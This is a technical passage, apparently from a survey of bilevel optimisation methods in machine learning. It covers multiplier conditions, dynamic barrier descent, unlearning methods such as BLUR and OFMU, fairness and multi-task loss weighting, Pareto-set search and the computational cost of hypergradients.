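With the smooth G, the weighted sum agrees with the bilevel problem only in the limit. Merchav and Sabach (2026), in *A First-Order Method for Nonconvex Simple Bi-Level Optimization*, measure this difference by how fast G rises with distance from its minimisers. If G rises in proportion to the distance, as the kinked G does, it has weak sharp minima, and their method reaches the set of minimisers in finitely many steps. If G rises with the square of the distance (quadratic growth), the method only approaches that set.

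### Why no finite multiplier exists

The textbook way to check a solution of "minimise F subject to G ≤ g*" is to look for a multiplier λ ≥ 0 with ∇F + λ∇G = 0, one of the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. When G is smooth, ∇G = 0 at every point that satisfies the constraint, because every such point minimises G. The condition then reduces to ∇F = 0, which is usually false at the solution. In the smooth toy problem, F has slope −2 at θ = 1 and G has slope 0, so no finite λ satisfies the condition.

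The KKT conditions are guaranteed to hold at an optimum only under a regularity condition on the constraint, which fails here. One common version, Slater's condition, requires a point that satisfies the constraint strictly, and no point has G < g*.

Reisizadeh and colleagues nevertheless define the solutions they aim for by two equations, ∇F + ζ∇G = 0 and ∇G = 0, where ζ is the multiplier. Together these imply ∇F = 0. In the smooth toy problem, F is flat only at θ = 2, where G has slope 2, so no point satisfies both equations, not even the solution. The same is true of the running example.

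A second-order condition can replace the failed one. Gong, Liu and Liu, in *Bi-objective Trade-off with Dynamic Barrier Gradient Descent*, published in 2021 under the title *Automatic and Harmless Regularization with Constrained and Lexicographic Optimization*, relax the constraint to ∇G = 0. The multiplier then becomes a vector ω, and the condition is

∇F + ∇²G ω = 0

where ∇²G is the Hessian of G. In words, F has no slope in any direction along which G stays flat. In the running example at (0, 0), ∇F = (−2, −2), and ω = (0.5, 0.75) solves the equation. That vector also describes how the weighted sum approaches the solution, since for large λ its minimiser is close to ω/λ.

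The condition assumes that ∇²G has constant rank near the solution, and this assumption fails at the edge of a flat region. The second derivative of the smooth toy G jumps from 0 to 2 at θ = 1, so the condition doesn't apply there either.

### Dynamic barrier gradient descent

Since no fixed multiplier works, Gong and colleagues compute a new one at every step, from the current gradients. Among all directions v with ∇G·v ≥ φ, they pick the one closest to ∇F. Here φ is the "dynamic barrier", which sets how fast G must fall. This small problem has an exact answer, so one step of the method is:

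1. Compute ∇F and ∇G at the current θ.
2. Set λ = max(0, (φ − ∇F·∇G) / ‖∇G‖²).
3. Update θ ← θ − η(∇F + λ∇G).

If a step on F alone would already lower G fast enough, λ is zero. Otherwise the method adds just enough of ∇G.

For strict priority, φ = β‖∇G‖², where β sets how much of a plain gradient step on G the method requires. For a constraint G ≤ c, φ = α(G − c), which is negative when G is below c, so G may then rise. The default takes the smaller of the two, with α = β = 1, and needs only a lower bound on G, such as zero for a squared error.

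At the split-parameter solution of the running example, (0.4, −0.2), ∇F = (−1.2, −2.4) and ∇G = (0.8, 0). With β = 1, λ = 1 + 0.96/0.64 = 2.5 and the direction is (0.8, −2.4). A step with η = 0.1 leads to (0.32, 0.04), which lowers F from 1.80 to 1.38 and G from 0.16 to 0.14.

Once the method reaches the Pareto front, ∇F and ∇G point in opposite directions. The multiplier cancels ∇F and leaves β∇G, so the method moves along the front towards the end where G is lowest.

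The threshold version also handles the concave front on which an updated multiplier spirals outward. With F = 1 − t², G = t and c = 0.5, the slopes are −2t and 1, so λ = α(t − 0.5) + 2t near the solution, and the update direction is α(t − 0.5). With small steps, t therefore moves straight to 0.5 without damping. Gong and colleagues attribute this kind of advantage to the fact that their method works directly on the constrained problem, whereas methods that adjust λ as a Lagrange multiplier are only guaranteed to work when the dual problem has the same optimal value as the constrained one. Unlike a weighted sum, their method needs a separate gradient for each loss at every step.

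### Orthogonal projection: BLOOP and BLUR

Hsieh, Thornton and colleagues (2024), in *Careful with that Scalpel*, treat the training loss as G and an auxiliary loss, such as robustness, as F. Their method, BLOOP, removes from ∇F the part that lies along ∇G and adds what is left to the training gradient:

direction = β∇G + ∇F − (∇F·∇G / ‖∇G‖²)∇G

To first order, the F part of the step then leaves G unchanged.

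Training with mini-batches (small random samples of the data) makes this harder. Suppose the true ∇G has length 1, ∇F points in the opposite direction, and the batch adds noise of length 10 at right angles to ∇G. Projecting ∇F against the noisy gradient removes only 1/101 of the conflict. If averaging many batches cuts the noise to length 0.1, the projection removes about 99% of it. BLOOP therefore projects against a moving average of recent training gradients. The average lags behind the current gradient, but noise is the bigger problem near a minimum of G, where the true gradient is close to zero.

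BLUR uses the same formula for unlearning. It steps through the parameters as follows:

1. Compute the forget gradient ∇G and the retain gradient ∇F.
2. Subtract from ∇F its component along ∇G.
3. Add β∇G and take a step against the result.

BLUR's multiplier is ζ = β − ∇F·∇G/‖∇G‖². The dynamic barrier method uses max(ζ, 0) instead, so the two methods take identical steps whenever ζ is positive. When the gradients agree strongly, ζ is negative, and BLUR removes a part of ∇F that would have lowered both losses.

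The smooth toy problem shows the worst case. With one parameter, all of ∇F lies along ∇G, so projection removes all of it and BLUR's update is plain gradient descent on G. Starting from θ = −2 with η = 0.1 and β = 1, θ converges to −1, where F = 9, and its distance from −1 shrinks by a fifth at each step. Dynamic barrier descent from the same start uses λ = 0, crosses the flat region, overshoots to 1.16 after seven steps and then approaches the solution θ = 1, where F = 1.

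A network with billions of parameters loses only one direction per step, so the damage is far smaller. Reisizadeh and colleagues also found that the forget and retain gradients mostly conflicted during unlearning on a news dataset, and the two rules are the same when the gradients conflict.

The paper's convergence theorem avoids the problem of the missing multiplier by bounding only the averages of ‖∇G‖² and ‖u‖² over a run of T steps, where u is the update direction, and not ζ. The first average falls like 1/T^(1/2) and the second like 1/T^(1/4). The paper concludes that both target equations hold in the limit, with ζ given by the formula above. But that formula divides by ‖∇G‖², which goes to zero. In the smooth toy problem with β = 1, ζ is 100 at θ = 1.01 and 1,000 at θ = 1.001, so the equations come closer to holding while the multiplier grows without limit. As θ approaches −1, ‖∇G‖²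 and ‖u‖² also go to zero while ζ goes to minus infinity, so a run that ends at F = 9 satisfies the theorem.

The bounds also concern averages over a run whose step size depends on its length, so they don't imply that the final model converges.

In exact arithmetic with unlimited training, β shouldn't affect which end of the front the method reaches, but in practice Reisizadeh and colleagues tune it. One of their tests builds on RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a model's internal representation of hazardous text towards a random direction. RMU minimises a weighted sum with a weight of 1,200 on the retain loss. BLUR's version runs for 150 steps with β = 0.00125, which amounts to a weight of 800 before projection. Its learning rate is 0.04, and multiplying that by β gives 0.00005, the same as RMU's learning rate on the forget loss. BLUR therefore still has a weight that needs tuning, and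 it is similar in size to RMU's.

### OFMU's two loops

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri use a penalty instead of a projection. They replace "θ minimises G" by the weaker requirement ∇G = 0 and minimise

F + ρ‖∇G‖²

with a weight ρ that grows during training. G here is the forget objective, including their term for the similarity of the two gradients. Each round has two parts:

1. Starting from the current model, take a small fixed number of gradient steps on G, typically 5 or 10.
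2. From the resulting point, take one step on F + ρ‖∇G‖², then raise ρ.

The gradient of the penalty is 2ρ∇²G∇G. Automatic differentiation can compute this product without forming the Hessian, but this still takes a lot of computation because G itself contains gradients through the similarity term.

They prove that as ρ goes to infinity, minimisers of the penalised loss approach points where ∇G = 0. Such a point may be a maximum of G. For example, if F = θ² and G = (θ² − 1)², then G is lowest at θ = ±1, but its gradient is also zero at θ = 0, a local maximum. Both F and the penalty are zero there, so θ = 0 minimises the penalised loss for every ρ. This matters for unlearning because a model that has memorised a text perfectly has a prediction-loss gradient near zero on it. Without the similarity term, the penalty would hardly move such a model from its starting point.

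Asif and Mohammadi Amiri acknowledge that the guarantee covers maxima and saddle points as well as minima. They rely on the inner loop, which takes steps on G in the first part of each round, to steer training towards minima.

Their lemma for the inner loop assumes that the objective they maximise is convex. A non-constant convex function has no maximum over an unbounded space, so the lemma covers no useful case. The standard argument needs a concave objective, which means a convex G. For non-convex losses, their bound on the gradient of the penalised loss contains a term proportional to 1/T, where T is the number of inner steps, and another for mini-batch noise. With T fixed at 5 or 10, running more rounds doesn't shrink either term.

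### What "stationary" means in the newer results

*On the Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Nonconvex Simple Bilevel Optimization* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) defines a point as (ε_F, ε_G)-stationary if ‖∇G‖² ≤ ε_G and ‖∇F + λ∇G‖² ≤ ε_F for some λ ≥ 0, which can be arbitrarily large. Roughly, this means that no small move lowers G by much, and no small move lowers F by much without raising G. Requiring λ ≥ 0 excludes the points near θ = −1 at which BLUR can stop.

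The definition can reject an exact solution while accepting points near it. In the running example, the exact solution (0, 0) fails for any ε_F below 8, because ‖∇F‖² = 8 there and, with ∇G = 0, no λ can offset ∇F. The weighted-sum minimiser for λ = 99, about (0.005, 0.0075), passes with ε_F = 0 and ε_G = 0.0008. Cao and colleagues state that the definition is equivalent to the description in terms of small moves, but (0, 0) is a counterexample. Their proof uses directions in which G falls at first order, and there are none where ∇G = 0.

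Under this definition, they prove that dynamic barrier descent needs on the order of ε⁻² steps to reach accuracy ε on both conditions. Gong and colleagues had analysed only the limit of infinitely small steps.

Plain gradient descent on a weighted sum achieves the same rate. If ∇F + λ∇G is close to zero, ‖∇G‖ is about ‖∇F‖/λ, so a weight proportional to 1/√ε brings ‖∇G‖² down to ε. By the standard analysis of gradient descent, the number of steps is then proportional to λ²/ε, and therefore to ε⁻². In the worst-case theory, then, dynamic barrier descent has no advantage over a well-chosen large weight. In Cao and colleagues' experiments on a two-parameter problem and a matrix factorisation, however, it did better on both stationarity conditions than fixed weights of various sizes. It also gave low values of both losses over a wide range of β, whereas the fixed-weight results depended heavily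 on λ.

Mini-batch noise makes the problem much harder, because the multiplier divides one noisy quantity by another that is close to zero. In *Stochastic Dynamic Barrier Perturbed Gradient Methods for Nonconvex Simple Bilevel Optimization*, Ahmadi, Cao and colleagues (2026) keep the multiplier bounded by adding a small constant κ to the denominator, making it ‖∇G‖² + κ. Their first method also assumes that training rarely visits regions where ∇G is small and the two gradients conflict. This is a strong assumption, since the solution usually lies in such a region. Their other two methods avoid the assumption but need more samples.

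Merchav and Sabach define stationarity differently and require G to be convex. They ask for G − g* to be small, and for F to fall only slowly along a straight line from the current point towards any minimiser of G. The steepest such rate of fall is the normalised Frank–Wolfe gap. In the smooth toy problem, the gap is 6 at θ = −1, which correctly marks the point as bad, and −2 at θ = 1, which counts as stationary. Their method combines accelerated steps on G with steps on G + ηF, where η shrinks over time, so it is in effect a weighted sum with a growing λ.

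| Result | Gradients | What becomes small | Cost for accuracy ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsieh and colleagues | mini-batch | ‖∇G‖² only | ε⁻⁴ |
| Reisizadeh and colleagues | exact | ‖∇G‖² and ‖∇F + ζ∇G‖², with ζ of either sign | ε⁻² for G, ε⁻⁴ for F |
| Cao and colleagues | exact | ‖∇G‖² and ‖∇F + λ∇G‖², with λ ≥ 0 | ε⁻² |
| Ahmadi and colleagues, no rare-visit assumption | mini-batch | the same as for Cao and colleagues | ε⁻⁶ gradients of F, ε⁻⁸ of G |
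| Merchav and Sabach | exact, with G convex | G − g* and the normalised Frank–Wolfe gap | ε⁻³ |

When the bound on gradient samples scales as ε⁻⁸, a tenfold gain in accuracy multiplies it by a hundred million. Such bounds describe the worst case and are a poor guide to how long a real network takes to train.

Merchav and Sabach also note that for a non-convex G, the gradient-based definitions don't bound how far G is above its global minimum. A poor local minimum also has ∇G = 0. So the Pareto proof applies to the exact solution, while the convergence theorems for deep networks lead only to points that look like solutions locally.

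### What strict priority costs

Even an exact solution can be a bad model, because under strict priority an arbitrarily small reduction in G justifies any increase in F. For example, we can tilt the smooth toy loss slightly, to G = max(0, |θ| − 1)² + 0.001θ. G then varies by only 0.002 between θ = −1 and θ = 1, but it has a single minimiser, θ = −1.0005. The bilevel solution moves there from θ = 1, so F rises from 1 to 9. The weighted-sum solution with λ = 10 barely changes, from 1.0909 to 1.0905.

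Losses measured on a finite sample always have small tilts like this one. Weight decay, a common penalty on the size of a network's parameters, also removes ties. Adding even weak weight decay to a convex G leaves exactly one minimiser, so F has no influence on the result.

At the other extreme, G may have no minimiser. BLUR's main forget loss, negative preference optimisation (NPO), is always positive and approaches zero as the model's probability for the unwanted text approaches zero. A language model gives every next word a positive probability, so the loss never reaches zero. If training can always push that probability lower, no model satisfies the constraint, and the bilevel problem as written has no solution. The result then depends on when training stops.

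Minimising F subject to G ≤ g* + ε, where ε is a small tolerance, fixes both problems. With ε = 0.01, the tilt changes the solution only slightly, from θ = 1.10 and F = 0.81 to θ = 1.09 and F = 0.83. If G approaches g* but never reaches it, some models still satisfy the constraint.

A tolerance usually restores a finite multiplier as well, because G has a non-zero slope at the edge of the allowed region. In the untilted problem the edge is at θ = 1 + √ε, and balancing the two slopes gives λ = (1 − √ε)/√ε, which is 9 for ε = 0.01 and 99 for ε = 0.0001. The multiplier grows without bound as ε approaches 0, so a tolerance close to zero brings back most of the numerical trouble.

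The tolerance should be larger than the noise in the measurement of G, or sampling error will still determine the outcome. The value g* is often unknown, but a developer can train on G alone first, record the lowest value reached, and set the threshold a little above it. This requires an extra training run.

Some algorithms include an implicit tolerance. With a fixed κ = 0.01 and β = 1, Ahmadi and colleagues' modified denominator makes exact-gradient training in the smooth toy problem settle at about θ = 1.12, where G is 0.015. Training reaches θ = 1 only if κ shrinks to zero. A developer who keeps κ fixed has therefore chosen a tolerance, but κ does not directly give its size in units of G.

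## Can a bilevel problem choose the trade-off?

Neither kind of bilevel problem described so far lets a developer choose a balanced compromise. Strict priority gives a solution at one end of the Pareto front, and splitting the parameters between a leader and a follower usually gives one that is not on the front. Another arrangement puts both competing losses on the lower level, which produces Pareto-optimal solutions, and uses the upper level to choose among them. In this section, F and G are still the two competing losses, and the upper-level loss is a third function, H, that measures how well a solution suits the developer.

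Suppose the developer wants the two losses in the running example to be equal, and so sets H = (F − G)². The lower level minimises F + λG, and the upper level minimises H over λ. For any λ, the lower-level solution is x = (4 + 2λ)/D and y = (4 + 3λ)/D, where D = 4 + 9λ + 4λ². H reaches zero at λ ≈ 0.78, where F and G are both about 0.63. The developer has to specify H but doesn't have to guess λ.

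### Learning the weights

BADR (Bilevel Adaptive Rescalarisation), a group-fairness method by Tanji and colleagues, works the same way. Its lower level minimises Σ λ_a F_a(θ), where F_a is the average loss for group a and the weights λ_a are non-negative and sum to one. H is the chosen fairness metric, such as the gap between the groups' error rates.

Changing a weight affects H only by shifting the trained model. To account for this, BADR keeps an extra vector v, as long as the parameter vector, and repeats three updates:

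1. θ ← θ − τ Σ λ_a ∇F_a
2. v ← v − ρ(∇H + Qv), where Q = Σ λ_a ∇²F_a
3. λ_a ← λ_a − γ ∇F_a·v for each group, followed by a projection back to non-negative weights that sum to one

Here τ, ρ and γ are step sizes. Once θ and v have converged, v = −Q⁻¹∇H and ∇F_a·v is the slope of H in λ_a. In the running example at λ = 1, v is about (0.28, 0.28) and ∇G·v is 0.68. The slope is positive, so λ should fall to reduce H.

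The Pareto guarantee comes entirely from the lower level. Any minimiser of a sum with positive weights is Pareto optimal, so the guarantee holds even if the upper level stops early or settles on a poor λ. Tanji and colleagues also assume that the group losses are strongly convex. Each weighted sum then has a single minimiser, which is Pareto optimal even when some weights are zero.

The upper level has a weaker guarantee. Over T steps, the average squared gradient of H with respect to the weights and the average squared distance from the lower-level solution both shrink like 1/T. The method can therefore converge to a local minimum of H, and the paper's plots of fairness against the weights show several. The assumptions fit the paper's logistic and ridge regressions, but not deep networks.

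BADR's solutions are Pareto optimal for the group losses, but not necessarily for accuracy and fairness. Suppose F and G are the losses of two equally large groups and the fairness metric is H = y². BADR puts all the weight on G and returns (0, 0), where H is 0 and the average loss is 1. The point (4/9, 0) also has H = 0, but its average loss is lower, at 0.78.

Tanji and colleagues make the opposite complaint about fairness penalties, which add H to the average loss. On three samples of US employment data, the penalised models were not on the Pareto front of group losses. The point (4/9, 0) is also off the front of its group losses, F = 1.31 and G = 0.25. Setting λ = 1.65 lowers both, to F = 1.06 and G = 0.24. So each method is efficient in the quantities it minimises. A penalty suits a developer who cares about average loss and the metric, and BADR suits one who will not harm any group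 unless another gains.

On 102 classification datasets with two gender groups, BADR's average unfairness on unseen data was 0.295, compared with 0.318 to 0.347 for four other ways of weighting the groups. Accuracy was about 76% for all five. In 40 regression runs, BADR's unfairness was 0.87, compared with 1.02 to 1.10 for the alternatives, and its prediction error was about 2% higher than with equal weights. BADR searches all the weightings for the fairest model, while the alternatives either ignore the unfairness metric or use it only to choose among models trained on a single group. BADR was therefore almost certain to win on the training data, so the unseen data are the better test. However, two groups leave only one free weight, which a simple sweep could also find, and the comparison omits fairness penalties. BADR should be more useful with many groups, where a grid of weights would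 be impractical. Tanji and colleagues time their solvers on up to 36 groups.

### Balancing many tasks

In multi-task learning, the upper level can aim for equal progress on every task. *Scalable Bilevel Loss Balancing for Multi-Task Learning* (Xiao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called BiLB4MTL, later renamed LDC-MTL. A small network produces the task weights, and the lower level trains the model on the weighted sum. The upper level minimises the gaps between the losses of neighbouring tasks in a list. With two tasks, this is |F − G|, so the ideal solution of the running example is again F = G = 0.63.

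Whether the losses are equal depends on their units. If G were twice as large everywhere, the same criterion would lead to the point where the original losses are F = 0.83 and G = 0.41. Xiao and colleagues therefore normalise the losses first, for instance by dividing each by its initial value. The choice of normalisation then partly determines the trade-off, as the weights did before.

To avoid second derivatives, they add a penalty for failing to solve the lower level:

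|F − G| + c(σ₁F + σ₂G − lowest possible value of σ₁F + σ₂G)

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the weights and c sets the strength of the penalty. Computing the last term requires training a second copy of the model. On the Cityscapes street-scene dataset, its gradient with respect to σ₁ and σ₂ was typically over 100 times smaller than the previous term's, so the paper drops it.

Dropping the term can change the answer. The method then runs gradient descent on |F − G| + c(σ₁F + σ₂G), over the model and the weights together. The weights appear only in the second part, which gradient descent can lower by shifting weight towards the smaller loss. In the limit, the method minimises |F − G| + c·min(F, G). With c = 1 this is the larger of the two losses, and the running example ends at F = G = 0.63 as intended. With c = 2 it is F + G, which gives F = 0.76 and G = 0.47. With c = 3 the best point has F = 1.17 and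 G = 0.18. A larger c should enforce the lower level more exactly, but here it moves the solution away from balance. At an exact lower-level solution, the kept and dropped gradients are equal and should cancel, so the shortcut is least accurate there.

On Cityscapes, the method still performed 0.57% better on average than separate networks, while FairGrad, the best rival method, was 5.18% worse and a weighted sum was 22.60% worse. The method needs only one gradient computation per step, however many tasks there are. Xiao and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, it converges to an approximately Pareto-stationary point, a weaker guarantee than the Pareto optimality that solving the lower level exactly would give.

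### When the front is concave

A lower level that minimises a weighted sum can't reach the concave parts of a front, whatever weights the upper level chooses. In the earlier example with F = 1 − t² and G = t, the lower level returns t = 0 or t = 1 for every λ. The losses are equal at t ≈ 0.62, but H = (F − G)² is 1 at both ends, so its slope in λ is zero and can't guide the upper level.

Minimising a different function of the losses can remove this limit. Squaring both losses gives (1 − t²)² + λt², which has its minimum at t² = 1 − λ/2, so λ ≈ 1.24 gives t ≈ 0.62, where the losses are equal. Squaring preserves the Pareto guarantee because, for non-negative losses, the sum of squares rises whenever either loss does.

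The weighted Chebyshev function, the larger of r₁F and r₂G, works for fronts of any shape. With r = (0.4, 0.6), both products are 0.3 at t = 0.5, and moving t either way raises one of them. When several solutions tie for the minimum, however, some may not be Pareto optimal. For example, if F = a² + 1 and G = b², every b between −1 and 1 minimises the larger loss when a = 0, but only b = 0 is Pareto optimal. Tanji and colleagues state that convex group losses are enough to make such minimax solutions Pareto optimal, but this example contradicts that. Strong convexity is enough because it rules out ties.

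### Choosing the weights from the gradients

*Pareto Efficient Fairness in Supervised Learning* (Kamani, Forsati and colleagues, 2021) puts the model on the upper level and the weights on the lower level. The competing losses are the overall prediction loss and one or more fairness gaps, so Pareto optimality here concerns the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. For the current model, the lower level picks non-negative weights, summing to one, that make the combined gradient as short as possible. Unless the model is already Pareto stationary, a small step against that gradient lowers every loss.

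This procedure doesn't choose a trade-off. In the running example, ∇F is zero at (1, 1), so the lower level gives F all the weight and the weighted loss is zero. The same happens with G at (0, 0). So the bilevel problem, taken literally, has two solutions, the two ends of the front. If the gradients are first scaled to unit length, as Kamani and colleagues describe, the weights for two losses are always equal and the problem reduces to minimising F + G.

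The algorithm solves neither version. It ignores how the weights change with the model and stops at the first Pareto-stationary point it reaches. In the concave example every t is Pareto stationary, so the algorithm stays wherever it starts. It can therefore end on a part of the front that no weighted sum reaches, but the starting point determines which part.

Kamani and colleagues state as a theorem that the bilevel solution is Pareto efficient, but their convergence result for non-convex losses shows only that the combined gradient becomes small, which implies approximate Pareto stationarity. In their experiments on the Adult census data and the COMPAS data on reoffending, the method equalised true-positive rates between groups with little loss of accuracy, but the overall true-positive rate fell on Adult.

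A second algorithm lets the user choose a ratio, π₁F = π₂G. It adds a third loss that is zero when the ratio holds, then looks for steps that lower all three losses. The search can get stuck in two ways. If the model reaches the right ratio before the front, the algorithm drops the third loss and continues to the front. If it reaches the front first, the algorithm minimises only the third loss, which moves the model along the front towards the ratio. Ten runs on Adult produced more than 15,000 points that did not dominate one another.

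### Searching the whole Pareto set

The upper level can also search the Pareto set without any weights. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient First-Order Optimization on the Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Learning*, minimise H over all weakly Pareto-optimal models. They express that constraint with a merit function, which is zero at exactly those models and positive elsewhere:

u(θ) = max over θ′ of min(F(θ) − F(θ′), G(θ) − G(θ′))

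At any point, u is the largest amount by which both losses could fall at once. It is about 0.135 at (0.4, −0.2), the split-parameter bilevel solution of the running example. The problem becomes a simple bilevel problem with u as the lower-level loss and H as the upper-level loss. Because this formulation doesn't use a weighted sum, it can reach concave parts of the front.

The merit function has kinks, so Chen and colleagues smooth it. Their version, v(θ), is minus the lowest value over θ′ of

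τ ln(e^((F(θ′) − F(θ))/τ) + e^((G(θ′) − G(θ))/τ)) + (l/2)‖θ − θ′‖²

The temperature τ controls the smoothing, and the last term keeps the trial model θ′ close to θ. The lowest value v can take is −τ ln 2. The paper requires v to equal this value, and claims that the set of models satisfying this condition becomes the whole weak Pareto set as τ and l go to zero.

That claim is wrong. v equals −τ ln 2 only if the best trial model is θ itself. Both exponentials are then 1, so the two losses have equal weight and a minimum requires ∇F + ∇G = 0. In the running example, only the λ = 1 point, (6/17, 7/17), satisfies this, for every positive τ and every l ≥ 0, so H has no effect on the result. Requiring v ≤ 0 instead would fix the formulation. Every weakly Pareto-optimal model meets that condition, and Chen and colleagues prove that with l = 0, no other model improves on a model that meets it by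 more than τ ln 2 in both losses.

H can still influence the solution found by the FOOPS algorithm because the algorithm uses a penalty. In its simplest version, FOOPS takes several gradient steps on the trial model, then one step on θ to reduce H + γ(v + τ ln 2). The penalty is at most γτ ln 2 at any Pareto-optimal model, so when τ is small, H can determine which of these models is selected. If γ grows while τ stays fixed, the solution moves to the equal-weight point.

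The term that keeps the trial model close also limits what the test can detect. The theory needs l to be large enough for the search over θ′ to be strongly convex, which means l above 4 in the earlier example where both losses are (θ² − 1)² + 0.3θ + 1. But any l above about 0.32 stops the trial model from reaching the deeper valley from the shallow one, so v has its lowest value at the shallow valley even though that point is dominated. For non-convex losses, the guarantee is therefore local again.

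Chen and colleagues give an example in which both weights and constraints fail:

F = 1 − e^(−(θ − 1)²)

G = 1 − e^(−(θ + 1)²)

The user wants 5F = 4G. The right answer is θ ≈ 0.095, where F is about 0.56 and G about 0.70. Both losses are concave there, so the weight that balances their slopes makes this point a local maximum of the weighted sum, and gradient descent moves away from it.

Imposing 5F = 4G as a constraint creates a different problem, because the equation also holds at θ ≈ 2.27, where F is 0.80 and G is almost 1. Decreasing θ from there would lower both losses but break the constraint, so a method that reaches this point can stay there. The Pareto-set formulation excludes the point because it is dominated, and uses H = (5F − 4G)² only to rank the remaining points.

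In a 20-parameter version, FOOPS reached the preferred solutions, while two constraint-based methods, PMTL and FERERO, failed to reach the front from some starting points. FOOPS also had the largest hypervolume on three pairs of image-classification tasks. Hypervolume is the area of loss pairs that a method's solutions dominate, up to a reference point. For the losses on the first pair, the hypervolume was 2.62 for FOOPS, 1.95 for FERERO and 1.68 for weighted sums. These results support the method in practice, but they don't test the exact constraint in the theory.

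### Several losses on the upper level

The leader can also have several competing losses, each of which depends on the follower's best response, as in *Multi-Objective Bilevel Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Pareto optimality then compares only the points that the follower would choose. Suppose the leader in the running example wants both F and G to be low, while the follower still minimises G. On the line y = −x/2, F is 1.25x² − x + 2 and G is x², so the leader's Pareto set runs from x = 0 to x = 0.4. Among all points (x, y), only the one at x = 0 on this line is Pareto optimal. At x = 0.2, for example, F is 1.85 and G is 0.04, while minimising the weighted sum with λ = 11.5 gives lower values of both, 1.80 and 0.008. Restricting the comparison to the line is right only if the follower will re-optimise after the leader chooses x.

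Each step of their method approximates the follower's response, then computes a hypergradient for every upper-level loss. It chooses the weights for combining them with two aims. The first is to keep the combined hypergradient short, as in Kamani and colleagues' method. The second, which comes from the Chebyshev function, is to put more weight on the losses that are largest after multiplication by the user's preferences r. A number u sets the balance between the two.

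Over K steps, the average squared length of the combined hypergradient falls like 1/K, provided that the follower's loss is strongly convex and the leader approximates the follower's response closely enough. The result is therefore approximately Pareto stationary, but the theorem doesn't determine where on the front it lies. The proof also relies on a lemma that holds for sufficiently small u. The lemma doesn't specify how small, and the experiments use u = 10. The preferences affect the result less as u shrinks. In a test with five objectives, though, raising one objective's preference to 0.8 gave it higher accuracy than the others, and raising it to 0.96 widened the gap.

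Zhang and colleagues explore the front by rerunning the method with different preferences. Minimising the Chebyshev function exactly for every preference r would give all weakly Pareto-optimal points, including those on concave parts of the front. But each run reaches only an approximately stationary point, and some of these points may dominate others. Discarding the dominated ones leaves the best points found, which still may not lie on the true front.

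## What does the gradient of a bilevel problem cost?

Training on a weighted sum takes one gradient per step. In a bilevel problem, accounting for the follower's response requires a hypergradient, the gradient of F that includes how the follower's solution shifts when x changes. An accurate hypergradient can take as much computing as dozens of ordinary gradients. Approximations that take less computing introduce errors, which can change where training ends.

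### The formula and its assumption

The hypergradient is the expression that has to be zero at a bilevel solution:

hypergradient = F_x − G_xy G_yy⁻¹ F_y

The first term is the direct gradient of F with respect to the leader's variables x. The second is the effect of x on F through the follower's response y, whose derivative dy/dx = −G_yy⁻¹G_yx follows from the implicit function theorem.

In the running example, F_x = 2(x − 1), F_y = 2(y − 1), G_yy = 2 and G_xy = 1, so the hypergradient is 2(x − 1) − (y − 1). It is zero at the bilevel solution (0.4, −0.2) and 1.5 at (1, −0.5), where alternating updates stop.

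The usual assumption is that G is strongly convex in y, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction. The follower then has exactly one best response, and the Hessian G_yy is invertible. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Newton-Based Methods for Bilevel Optimization Beyond Lower-Level Strong Convexity* that the formula is generally unavailable when several responses tie for best. Deep networks violate the strong convexity assumption, and their training rarely reaches a minimum, so in practice people apply the formula at whatever point the follower has reached.

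### Why nobody stores the Hessian

G_yy has one entry for every pair of follower parameters. For a follower with a million parameters, that is 10¹² entries, or 4 terabytes at four bytes each. Factorising the matrix to solve equations with it takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations, or nearly an hour on a chip that does 10¹⁴ per second. With a billion parameters, the gradient takes up only 4 gigabytes, but the matrix takes up 4 million terabytes, and factorising it on the same chip would take about 100,000 years.

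The formula can do without the matrix if we work from right to left:

1. Find the vector v that solves G_yy v = F_y.
2. Compute G_xy v.
3. Subtract the result from F_x.

Solving for v requires only Hessian-vector products. The product G_yy v is the rate at which G_y changes as y moves along v. Automatic differentiation can compute it by differentiating the scalar G_y·v with respect to y, and differentiating the same scalar with respect to x gives G_xy v.

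In benchmarks on ICLR Blogposts, the research blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, a Hessian-vector product took two to four times as long as a gradient and used two to three times the memory. The networks were an image classifier (ResNet34), a vision transformer and the language model BERT. With the JAX library, the product took two to three times as long as a gradient, but with PyTorch it took four to five times as long on the two transformers.

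### Backpropagating through the follower's training

Unrolling avoids the linear system in v. Suppose the follower starts at y₀ and takes K steps, y_{k+1} = y_k − ηG_y(x, y_k). The whole run is then one long formula for y_K in terms of x, and backpropagation can differentiate it:

1. Run the K steps and save every y_k.
2. Set u = F_y and c = F_x at (x, y_K).
3. Go back through the steps from last to first. At each one, replace c by c − ηG_xy u and then u by u − ηG_yy u, with both second derivatives evaluated at that step's y_k.
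4. Use c as the hypergradient.

Each backward step requires about one Hessian-vector product. As Grazzi and colleagues explain, the result is the exact gradient for a leader whose follower stops after K steps. It is a biased estimate of the true hypergradient, and when G is smooth and strongly convex, the error is at most (c₁K + c₂)q^K for some constants c₁, c₂ and q < 1.

Because of the factor K, extra steps can make the estimate worse at first. *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs, 2026) analyses this effect. For example, if G = xy²/2 − y, the best response is 1/x, so at x = 1 it equals 1 and has slope −1. Ten steps of gradient descent from y = 10 with η = 0.1 reduce the follower's distance from its best response from 9 to 3.1, but the error in the slope grows from 1 to 3.1 and doesn't fall below 1 again until step 33. The running example doesn't have this problem,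 because its second derivatives are constant.

Truncation leaves the early steps out of the backward pass. This ignores the influence of x on those steps, but the derivative is also least reliable there. Mehmood and colleagues calculate that if a backward step takes as much computation as three forward steps, running 800 steps and differentiating the last 400 takes the same computation as running 500 and differentiating them all. Warm-starting, which begins each follower run where the previous one ended, has a similar effect. In the example above, the slope error falls from the first step when the run starts at y = 1.1.

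Memory is the main limit on unrolling. Plain backpropagation stores every intermediate result of all K steps, but most implementations store only the parameters and optimiser state at each step and recompute the rest. With a billion parameters and the Adam optimiser, which keeps two extra numbers per parameter, each saved step takes 12 gigabytes, so a thousand steps take 12 terabytes. *Natural Hypergradient Descent* (2026) notes that this growth limits how many steps people unroll in practice. *Bilevel Optimization of Topology and Hyperparameters (BOTH)* (2026) still uses unrolling, arguing that even a short run gives an informative gradient.

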